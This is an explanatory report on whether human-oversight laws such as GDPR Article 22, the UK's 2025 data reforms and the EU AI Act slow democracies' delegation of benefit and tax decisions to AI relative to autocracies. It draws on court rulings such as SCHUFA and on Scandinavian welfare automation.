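# Human-oversight laws and the speed at which democracies delegate government decisions to AI

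## Why regime type might affect how fast governments hand decisions to AI

Public authorities make a great many decisions about individuals each year, such as who receives a pension, how much tax a household owes and whether a claimant qualifies for sick pay. Computers now do much of this work, and artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of cases that authorities could leave to a machine. Delegation here means letting an AI or other automated system decide a matter that an official would otherwise decide, whether the law openly allows this or it just happens in practice. Many democracies restrict delegation through human-oversight mandates, which are binding rules that require a human to make, approve, monitor or be able to reverse a decision made with an automated system. Some of these rules give individuals a right against decisions made by machine alone, some place duties on the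 organisations that build or use AI, and others are part of administrative law or the rules on public purchasing.

If human-oversight laws work, they should slow delegation. If autocracies have no comparable laws, democracies might delegate more slowly than autocracies. That would reverse a common assumption that autocrats can more easily wait because they are insulated from political pressure.

Sweden's administration has automated some decisions since the 1970s, long before the current interest in AI (Swedish National Audit Office, 2020). Thirteen agencies told the auditors that they had made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, and that software made 121 million of those with no official involved. None of the decisions used AI. A country can evidently delegate most of its routine decisions to ordinary software, so the number of AI projects it has is a poor measure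 of how much it has delegated.

### Four degrees of delegation

When a worker claims sickness benefit with a doctor's certificate, an authority must decide whether the worker qualifies, how much to pay and for how long.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the system only collects the certificate and the earnings record into a file, which an officer reads before deciding. Slovakia handles sickness benefit roughly like this, according to *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025), a survey of the EU countries and Norway for the EU agency Eurofound. Software generates the file, and an officer calculates the benefit and issues the decision.

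A system can also recommend that an officer pay a claim, refuse it or look at it more closely, but the officer still makes the decision. German family benefit offices use software this way for one narrow task, checking students' enrolment certificates. Child benefit can continue past 18 for a student, who must upload a certificate twice a year. The software estimates the probability that the upload is an enrolment certificate, checks that it concerns the right child and period, and looks for a known German university. An employee then accepts or rejects the upload.

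Recommendations can strongly influence outcomes even when they aren't final decisions. Sweden's social insurance agency uses machine learning to score benefit applicants and flag some for investigation. In Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, journalists who obtained data on one of the agency's models found that it was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, although random samples showed that women made no more mistakes in their applications.

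Further up, the system decides the whole award, which takes effect once an officer approves it. The officer only has to find no reason to object, rather than form a decision as they would after receiving a recommendation. Norway's sickness benefit comes close to this. Software checks whether the sick leave has outlasted the days the employer must pay for and whether the claimant meets the earnings and coverage rules. A caseworker steps in only to confirm the checks or handle anything unusual.

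Finally, the system may decide alone. Norway's welfare agency, Nav, tells applicants that it settles some claims "without a person having been involved" (Nav, 2024). These include claims for child benefit, unemployment benefit and retirement pensions. The system looks for overlapping benefits, checks that it has all the information it needs, tests the claim against the legal criteria, sets the payment period and writes the notice. Mothers often receive child benefit without applying, because the registration of a birth triggers the award. Claimants still have the right to have a caseworker assess their case, and they can appeal.

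A single system can combine different degrees of automation. Dubois and Peroni report that 70 per cent of Norwegian sickness benefit decisions were automatic in December 2024, but case handlers assess every denial. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, does let its system refuse some claims for other benefits. Across the countries in the survey, full automation of assessments remains rare.

Most of the legal argument is about the line between a human signing off on a system's decision and the system deciding alone. A solely automated decision is a decision about a person reached without meaningful human involvement, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as meaningful. The reviewer, the human whom a mandate places between the system's output and its effect, may study each case or may approve whatever appears on the screen. Review is nominal when it formally satisfies the mandate but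 almost never changes the outcome. The system then decides alone in practice, even though an official signs the letter.

### Gradual disempowerment and the insulated ruler

Much of the interest in the speed of delegation comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It describes how people could lose control gradually, without the sudden jump in capabilities or coordinated betrayal by AI systems that most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and officials. AI is a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of these roles, including decision-making, so organisations that adopt it do better than those that hold back. Each step is small and sensible on its own, but eventually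 the institutions no longer need the people they were supposed to serve.

According to notes by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on an interview with David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, he thinks democracy grew out of competitive pressure between nations and owed little to moral enlightenment. If he is right, democracy could weaken once that pressure stops favouring it.

Routine government decisions matter here, though modestly. An official who handles sickness claims can notice that a rule produces absurd results, complain about it, interpret it generously or refuse to apply it. A government that employs thousands of such officials depends on their cooperation. Laws requiring human oversight would preserve some of that dependence even after employing them no longer made financial sense.

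*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, grants that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way but doubts that leaders would. It argues that leaders have selfish reasons to avoid losing control completely, are few enough to coordinate, and would have truthful advisers to warn them if AI were well aligned (reliably pursuing the aims people set for it). It considers a great concentration of power in human hands more likely. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, given how selfish and error-prone human decision-makers are. Someone who accepted that argument would see a democracy's slowness to delegate as a problem to fix.

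The usual assumption, which follows from the emphasis on competition, is that autocracies should be the last to hand decisions to AI. An elected government has to deliver services within a budget to voters who dislike both queues and taxes, while an opposition promises to do it better. Like a firm whose rivals will cut their costs if it does not, it should replace people with machines wherever machines are cheaper. A ruler who cannot lose an election can put up with a slow and expensive bureaucracy, and he may even prefer one, since official posts reward supporters.

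This argument is deduced from incentives, and it has weaknesses. A ruler who is safe from voters can still face foreign competitors. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the race for scientific and economic primacy draws in authoritarian states along with everyone else. But it also gives rulers a reason to hesitate, because an AI system has no loyalty or sense of sacrifice to appeal to and secret police cannot frighten it into compliance. Much also depends on which decisions are delegated. To stay in control, a ruler needs to control succession, the army and the security services. It is far from obvious that he gives up anything he values when software replaces the clerk who approves sick pay, and he may be glad to depend on fewer clerks.

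### The reversal claim

An opposing argument is that authoritarian governments can adopt AI faster than democracies, a difference some strategists call the "democracy speed gap". On this view, authoritarian governments can order AI into use across the state without parliamentary debate, public consultation or judicial review, while democracies must work through privacy law, legislative oversight and procurement rules. Lorna Enow, a master's student in public policy at Oxford, discusses this worry in *The 30-Day problem*, which starts from a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She gives the hypothetical example of a Chinese decision on Monday that leads to a nationwide system by Friday, but rejects the choice between speed and democracy as a false one. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s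 death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that people often take the autocratic advantage for granted, and finds the reality more complicated.

The speed gap concerns the deployment of AI tools of every kind, and governments can deploy AI without delegating many decisions to it. Facial recognition cameras, for example, give police officers information, but the officers may still make every arrest decision themselves. The narrower reversal claim is that oversight mandates make democracies slower than autocracies to delegate decisions to AI. This claim depends on four premises.

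- **Premise 1: the mandates bind.** They apply to the decisions that governments want to automate, and agencies obey them or suffer consequences when they do not.
- **Premise 2: they reduce delegation in substance and not only in form.** The humans whom the law keeps in the process really do settle cases, or the law stops some systems from going into use.
- **Premise 3: autocracies lack equal limits.** Neither their laws nor their rulers' own caution holds delegation back to the same extent.
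- **Premise 4: the effect outweighs the pressures the other way.** The drag from the mandates is larger than the extra push that elections, budgets and competition give to democracies.

The claim that human-oversight laws make democracies slower than autocracies to delegate decisions to AI rests on three assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false. The laws must be enforced, or they change nothing. Human review must be more than nominal, or agencies will pay reviewers' salaries while AI still makes the decisions. Finally, autocracies must not restrain themselves just as much for their own reasons, or both kinds of state will delegate slowly and regime type will explain little.

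Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook. A mandate could slow a democracy considerably, but the democracy could still delegate faster than an autocracy because it was under so much more pressure to delegate. For democracies to delegate more slowly than autocracies, the difference in restraint between the two kinds of regime has to exceed the difference in pressure. Evidence that a law delayed a system in one country is relevant to the first two premises, but it cannot establish how democracies compare with autocracies.

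### What "slower" can mean

"Slower" has at least three senses, and a country may be slow in one of them and quick in another.

The most obvious reason democracies might delegate more slowly is that legal permission may come later. A legislature may take years to let an agency decide by machine, or may allow it for only one benefit at a time. This legal work can continue long after automation has become routine. In Norway, for example, the government has appointed a committee to examine changes to social security law, partly to make fully or partly automated processing easier, according to a Norwegian letter to Estonia's Ministry of Social Affairs (*Request regarding structure, organisation and design of national social security legislation* (2026)).

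Slower delegation can also mean that a smaller share of decisions is made without a human. The date when a country legalises full automation is a weak guide to this share, because a country might legalise it ten years after its neighbour and then automate nearly everything within a year. The share can also mislead, because simple, favourable decisions usually make up most of the total. An authority that automates every approval and sends every refusal to a caseworker will report a high share, even though humans still decide the cases in which claimants have most to lose.

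The remaining sense is more human time per decision. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year and an officer spends half an hour on each, for a total of 50,000 hours. The office then buys a system that drafts every award, and officers spend three minutes approving each one, which reduces the total to 5,000 hours. The share of decisions made without a human hasn't changed, because an officer still approves every claim. But nine tenths of the human work has gone, and possibly most of the human judgement with it. Human time per decision may be the most informative measure for concerns about disempowerment, but governments have less reason to collect it than the other two.

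### Which states count as democracies

Comparative researchers often sort countries by regime type using Regimes of the World, a classification by the political scientists Anna Lührmann, Marcus Tannenberg and Staffan Lindberg. It draws on data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project for which several experts per country answer detailed questions about elections, courts and civil liberties. The counts and examples below come from V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

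| Regime type | Defining features | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty election for the chief executive, or none for the legislature | 35 | China, United Arab Emirates |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for both, but too little freedom or fairness for them to be meaningful | 57 | Hungary, Singapore, Russia |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom |
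| Liberal democracy | The same, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Germany, Norway, Sweden, South Korea |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries in a "grey zone" around the boundary between the two, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* gives the example of Zambia, which an earlier version of the data moved from autocracy to democracy in 2005 because its score rose from 0.49 to just over the 0.5 threshold.

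Two features of the scheme bear on the reversal claim. First, an oversight mandate and an autocratic government can coexist in one country. Hungary belongs to the European Union, so EU rules on automated decisions apply there as they do in Germany. Second, the two rival arguments rely on different parts of the definition. The pressure to delegate comes from elections, which every democracy in the table has. The force of a mandate depends on courts and legislatures that can hold an executive to the law, and the classification requires strong constraints of that kind only from liberal democracies. The United States dropped out of that group in 2025, when its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third while its elections remained largely unaffected.

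## The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

The oldest human-oversight mandate is an individual's right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone. In the European Union, this right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since May 2018. Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, with three exceptions. Public authorities can usually rely only on the exception for decisions permitted by law, so for governments the right is mostly a requirement to get the legislature's permission before delegating.

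### From France's data law to the GDPR

France enacted the first version of this right in January 1978. Four years earlier, the newspaper *Le Monde* had revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on citizens through a single identification number, and the outcry led to a general law on computer files. The law was strictest with the courts, which could not base any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government agencies and private firms could use such a profile if it was not the sole basis for the decision. People also gained a right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

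The right has remained limited to *solely* automated decisions through every later revision. This limit is still weak, because an official who glances at the profile and signs can always argue that the decision rests partly on his own judgement.

The EU took up the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. When the European Commission explained a draft of the directive in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may rely on it too heavily and in effect give up responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. This bias affects people who take part in a decision, so Article 15, which applied only when no human took part, did little to address it.

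Article 15 also covered only processing meant to evaluate a person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and each member state had to write it into national law. A 2014 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, showed how limited it was. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned that credit scoring led to an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score without examining the case further, and that the score was merely preparation if an employee of the lender made the final decision.

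The GDPR replaced the directive and applies directly in every member state. It dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate a person, so on an ordinary reading Article 22 covers even a child benefit award that software calculates from a birth date and an address. It added an exception for decisions based on the person's explicit consent, and a minimum list of safeguards. It also raised the penalties, so that a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether regulators may fine its public authorities.

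### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Most disputes concern one of these conditions.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble, which is not binding but helps courts interpret the articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Both are final answers to an applicant. It was unclear until the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 whether an intermediate result, such as a score, could also be a decision.

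The usual reference for the meaning of "solely" is a set of guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted jointly in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing a role for a human. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. It is difficult to prove that a review is nominal, because an agency can easily show that an official approved each case, while a claimant can seldom show how long the official spent on it.

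A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights or legal status. The authorities' examples include refusing a child or housing benefit and denying citizenship. Similarly significant effects include those on a person's access to credit, work, education or health care. The wording does not limit the article to unfavourable decisions, so a system that grants a pension by itself needs an exception, as does one that refuses it.

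Article 22 is harder to apply when software only selects people for further review. The Swedish model that Lighthouse Reports examined flagged benefit applicants for investigation but did not itself refuse them benefits. The effect of a flag would seem significant if payments stopped for two months while an investigator worked through a backlog, but not if the investigation took an afternoon and the applicant never noticed. Article 22 may therefore apply to a system in one office and not to the same system in another, depending on what the staff do with its output.

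### Why a public authority needs a law

An organisation may make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it.

The contract exception suits banks, insurers and online shops, but it is of little use to a tax office or a benefits agency, because people do not owe tax or receive sick pay under a contract. Consent is not much more useful to them, because it must be freely given, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly when one of them is a public authority. Someone who needs housing benefit to pay the rent, for example, cannot realistically refuse the conditions attached to it.

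That leaves authorisation by law, which must apply to the authority in question and contain suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The authorisation must come from the legislature, or from rules that the legislature has empowered a minister to make, so an agency cannot obtain it by drafting a policy or buying a better system. Some countries have passed broad authorisations, while others permit automation one benefit at a time.

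The safeguards also differ for governments. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not set this minimum for decisions authorised by law. The preamble suggests that people should have these protections in every case, but the binding text lets the legislature choose which safeguards are suitable. A parliament could conclude that a good appeal procedure is enough and that nobody needs to review cases before a decision is made.

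Article 22 has a stricter rule for solely automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. These decisions require either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Many welfare decisions involve health data, so the stricter rule covers much of what governments might want to automate.

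### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

A bank refused a loan to a German applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied it with negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay by looking at how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked what data SCHUFA held about her and how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made their own decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take further action, so OQ sued, and the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

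SCHUFA argued that it made no decision itself and that a bank did not decide solely by automated means if an employee was involved, reasoning that Germany's highest civil court had accepted in 2014. The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 (*SCHUFA*, C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

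The Court read "decision" broadly, to include acts that affect a person in practice even if another organisation sends the refusal. Its main reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it to the applicant. The bank might have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how the score worked. Two organisations could then avoid Article 22 just by dividing the work between them.

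The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a breach does not depend on anyone invoking the right. This settled an old argument over whether the phrase "right not to be subject to" lets an organisation automate freely until somebody objects. The ruling matters a great deal for governments because few claimants know they have this right, and an agency could otherwise automate thousands of decisions before the first complaint.

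*SCHUFA* did not ban credit scoring, because the agency could still rely on one of the exceptions. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German provision on scoring was an adequate authorisation, but said that any such provision must meet all the GDPR's conditions. The Court also did not define "strongly". Its ruling covers a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but gives no percentage at which a score stops being a decision and becomes one piece of evidence among others.

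### A benefit score before and after the judgment

Suppose a city's housing benefit office sends each application to a separate government data agency, which returns the probability that the applicant has understated their income. Out of 1,000 applications, 100 score above the office's warning threshold. Caseworkers open each of these 100 files, see the warning and refuse 97.

Before *SCHUFA*, the city could answer any complaint by saying that the data agency had merely supplied information and that a named official had made each refusal. If an applicant asked the data agency for its reasoning, the agency would reply that it had made no decision, and the housing office would reply that it did not know how the score worked. A court could still find that the caseworkers' review was a token gesture, but somebody would have to prove it with evidence from inside the office.

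After *SCHUFA*, the 97 refusals are strong evidence that the score itself was the decision. The data agency then needs an exception, and the only plausible one is a law that authorises automated scoring of housing benefit claims and protects applicants. Without such a law, the score is unlawful even though a human signed every refusal. The applicant can also demand an explanation from the data agency, which is the body able to give one.

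Now suppose that the caseworkers ask all 100 applicants for bank statements and approve 45 of the applicants. The score still determines who has to send in statements, but not who receives the benefit. The city could reasonably argue that its officials do not draw strongly on the score in deciding. Its staff would spend many more hours on the cases, and that kind of extra work would slow delegation in practice.

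The Court's ruling in *SCHUFA* was about contracts, so extending it from loans to benefits is an inference. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court made that inference within two weeks of the ruling. Its case concerned a system that the public employment service had designed to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, with advisers making the final choice of support. Citing *SCHUFA*, the judges overturned a decision that had cleared the system and held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did.

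### What an explanation must contain

A right against automated decisions is of little use to someone who cannot find out how the system reached its result. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this required a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

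An Austrian mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as too great a risk. An Austrian court found that the agency had failed to explain the assessment adequately. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, took no action and considered that the agency had already told her enough. CK went back to court, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

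On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22) that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the organisation actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computing step does not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the outcome. For example, CK might learn that the agency would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at the same address for three years instead of one.

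Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. If an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court also ruled out national laws that exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

An agency that buys a system from a private supplier must therefore be able to explain individual results, and cannot just refer claimants to the supplier's confidentiality clause. This is fairly easy with software that follows fixed rules. With a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of factors, explaining one result accurately can require extra testing, and some agencies may find it easier to choose a simpler model. Any resulting delay comes from the duty to explain, and would occur even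 if no human reviewed the cases.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations previously needed an exception to make any solely automated decision about people. They may now make most such decisions as long as they provide safeguards.

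Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The main remaining restriction, in Article 22B, covers the same kinds of sensitive data as the EU rule. A significant decision that uses such data may be solely automated only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest in processing the data and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. An organisation also may not fully automate a significant decision on the ground of "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis in the Act for purposes such as preventing crime.

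For a British public authority, the effect depends largely on the kind of data it uses. A council that calculates a discount from income and household size no longer needs a specific law authorising a solely automated decision, only the usual legal basis for its public task and the safeguards. A department that assesses disability benefits uses medical evidence, so it still needs authorisation in law.

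The new rules also move human involvement from before the decision to after it. In the earlier example, officers spent half an hour on each of 100,000 claims, or 50,000 hours in all. If the system now decides every claim alone and 2 per cent of claimants ask for a human, the office needs only 1,000 hours to give each of them the same half hour. It can then comply fully with Article 22C while leaving 98 per cent of claims entirely to the system.

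What counts as meaningful human involvement still matters a great deal, because the articles do not apply to decisions that have it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a view close to that of the European authorities. Under its guidance on AI, reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation and must not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it against all the available information, including factors the system did not consider. When assessing whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must also consider, under the Act, how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

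These standards are less secure than they look. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying when human involvement is or is not meaningful. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA*, but the judgment came after Brexit and does not bind them, so it is uncertain whether a score would count as a decision in the UK when an official draws strongly on it. In December 2025, the European Commission nonetheless renewed its finding that British law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's.

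### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed its own loosening in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, both agree to it.

The Commission's draft rewrote the opening of Article 22. It replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a provision that allowed an organisation to make them "only where" one of the three familiar exceptions applies. This is still a prohibition with exceptions, but it reads as a permission with conditions and no longer explicitly gives the person a right.

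The more practical change, to the contract exception, would let an automated decision qualify as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a cautious lawyer might tell a lender that automation cannot be necessary if staff could read the applications, and the proposal would remove that doubt.

National governments did not like the new structure. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first Council compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the second compromise kept the prohibition, with limited exemptions, and kept the provision as an individual right, as several governments had requested. In its preamble, however, the second compromise accepted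 the Commission's point about contracts.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised compromise of 21 May, restores the phrase "the right not to be subject to" and repeats the exception for decisions authorised by law. The minimum safeguards still apply only to the contract and consent exceptions. The preamble adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated options should choose the least intrusive, but this test does not compare automated decisions with human ones.

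The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the same explanation of Article 22, including the statement that a human's ability to make a decision does not stop an organisation from automating it. Member states adopted their final mandate on 21 October, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary of the mandate, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but mentions no change to automated decisions. That suggests the final mandate kept the June approach, though a news summary is weak evidence for the exact wording of one article.

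Parliament has yet to take a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) found that the joint draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking* by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which negotiations with the Council can begin. The 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law until those negotiations finish.

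| Rule | Starting point | Decisions for a contract | Decisions by a public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibition with exceptions | Allowed if necessary, with safeguards | Usually need a law that authorises them |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Allowed only where an exception applies | Allowed even if a human could decide | No change |
| Council compromise, spring 2026 | Prohibition with exceptions | Allowed even if a human could decide | No change |
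| UK since February 2026 | Allowed with safeguards, except for sensitive data | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Allowed with safeguards; sensitive data usually needs authorisation in law |

The right-hand column is the one relevant to the reversal claim. Neither EU text changes the exception that governments rely on, so a European benefits agency would need a law authorising such decisions under either text. Only the UK has let authorities make them without such a law, and only for part of their work. Banks and online businesses would gain far more from the EU reform than ministries would.

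### The case for loosening and the objections

Supporters of reform argue that the old rule's burden on organisations outweighs the protection it gives. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended that Britain abolish Article 22, arguing that it forced organisations to maintain a separate manual process for people who did not want a machine to decide. The government consulted on abolition, met strong opposition and later chose to rewrite the article instead. The taskforce had a point about routine cases. If software can confirm in a second that a claimant meets simple legal criteria, there is no benefit in making the claimant wait a week for an official.

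The Commission's case rests more on legal certainty and competitiveness. Organisations do not know what "necessary" means, so the cautious ones keep humans involved where the law may not require it. Business groups wanted the Council to go further with simplification in general. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

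EDRi regards Article 22 as one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed the Council's retreat. The best argument for this position is that a prohibition makes the organisation responsible for finding a legal ground before it automates. Under the British rules, the claimant must read the notice, suspect a mistake and ask for a human, perhaps after payments have stopped. People who are ill, in debt or unsure of the language are less likely to do so, and they are over-represented among benefit claimants. A duty to inform them helps, but it does not make them more able to complain.

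The objection to the reform of the contract exception is that it makes the word "necessary" meaningless. If a decision can be "necessary" even though a human could make it just as well, it is hard to think of a routine commercial decision that would fail the test. Supporters can reply that the contract must still require a decision of that kind, and that the customer keeps the right to human intervention afterwards. That reply is fair, but it accepts the British model of automating first and reviewing on request.

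Changes elsewhere in the Omnibus could weaken Article 22. People usually have to know about an automated decision before they can challenge it, and they often find out by asking an organisation for their data. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse such requests, or charge for them, when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. The proposal might well apply to a driver who wants evidence for an employment claim. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers. Turki also noted that the Commission had made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

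The Council of the EU narrowed this too. Its May compromise keeps the existing rule that organisations can refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, for instance because they are repetitive. It replaces the Commission's addition with a provision that would let an organisation refuse when it can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as when someone makes a request deliberately to burden a public authority. The compromise would also relax the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data in some simple situations, but Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that this would not apply to dealings with public authorities. An agency would still have to tell a claimant that a machine had decided the case.

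## The duty to design and staff human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), regulates the systems that produce decisions, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from a particular kind of decision. Many of the Act's duties apply before a system handles its first case, much as EU law on toys or lifts requires a manufacturer to show that a product is safe before selling it. The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, and an agency that builds its own system is both.

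The Act's oversight duties do not bind anyone yet. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. They cover only high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. Until they apply, they do not legally prevent a European benefits agency from delegating any decision to AI.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

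Suppose a national agency receives 100,000 housing benefit claims a year and wants to buy a machine-learning system that reads each application and recommends an award or a refusal. The supplier, as provider, must first work out whether the system is high-risk.

Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. Others are high-risk because the provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as policing, migration, education, employment and the courts. The list also includes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains, so it covers the housing benefit system.

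The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of a national market surveillance authority. The assessment depends on the purpose described in the provider's instructions, contracts and sales material. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot promote a general-purpose assistant to benefit offices and avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in the small print. An agency that sets an ordinary chatbot to assess claims can itself become the provider and take on the extra duties of that role.

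Much government software is not AI under the Act's definition. An AI system must infer from its input how to generate an output, and a program that multiplies the rent by a fixed percentage does not do this. None of the 121 million automated decisions that Sweden's auditors counted used AI, so the Act would probably not have applied to any of them. The boundary is unclear, because the amendment's list of AI technologies includes expert systems, which can consist largely of rules written by people. Still, an agency that finds the Act burdensome can often automate a benefit with fixed rules and delegate just as many decisions.

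### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseers to do five things:

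- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions. The supplier might have to warn the agency that the model is less reliable for self-employed applicants.
- Remain aware of automation bias. The software could ask caseworkers to record their own view of a claim before it shows the recommendation.
- Interpret the output correctly. A recommendation to refuse could come with the main factors behind it.
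- Disregard, override or reverse the output. A caseworker must be able to grant a claim that the system would refuse.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely. The agency could then go back to processing claims by hand.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, but it does not set how often they must do them or generally require a human to read every case. An agency might well comply if its system decided claims alone while a small team watched the refusal rate and could halt the system at any time. Article 22 of the GDPR would still forbid this unless a law authorised it. The AI Act therefore affects how an agency delegates decisions more than whether it may delegate them.

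The power to stop the system is of little use unless someone can take over its work. An agency that had cut its staff time from 50,000 hours a year to 5,000, as in the earlier example, could process only one claim in ten by hand, so its managers would be very reluctant to stop the system even if they seriously doubted its output. Article 14 does not require the agency to keep staff in reserve.

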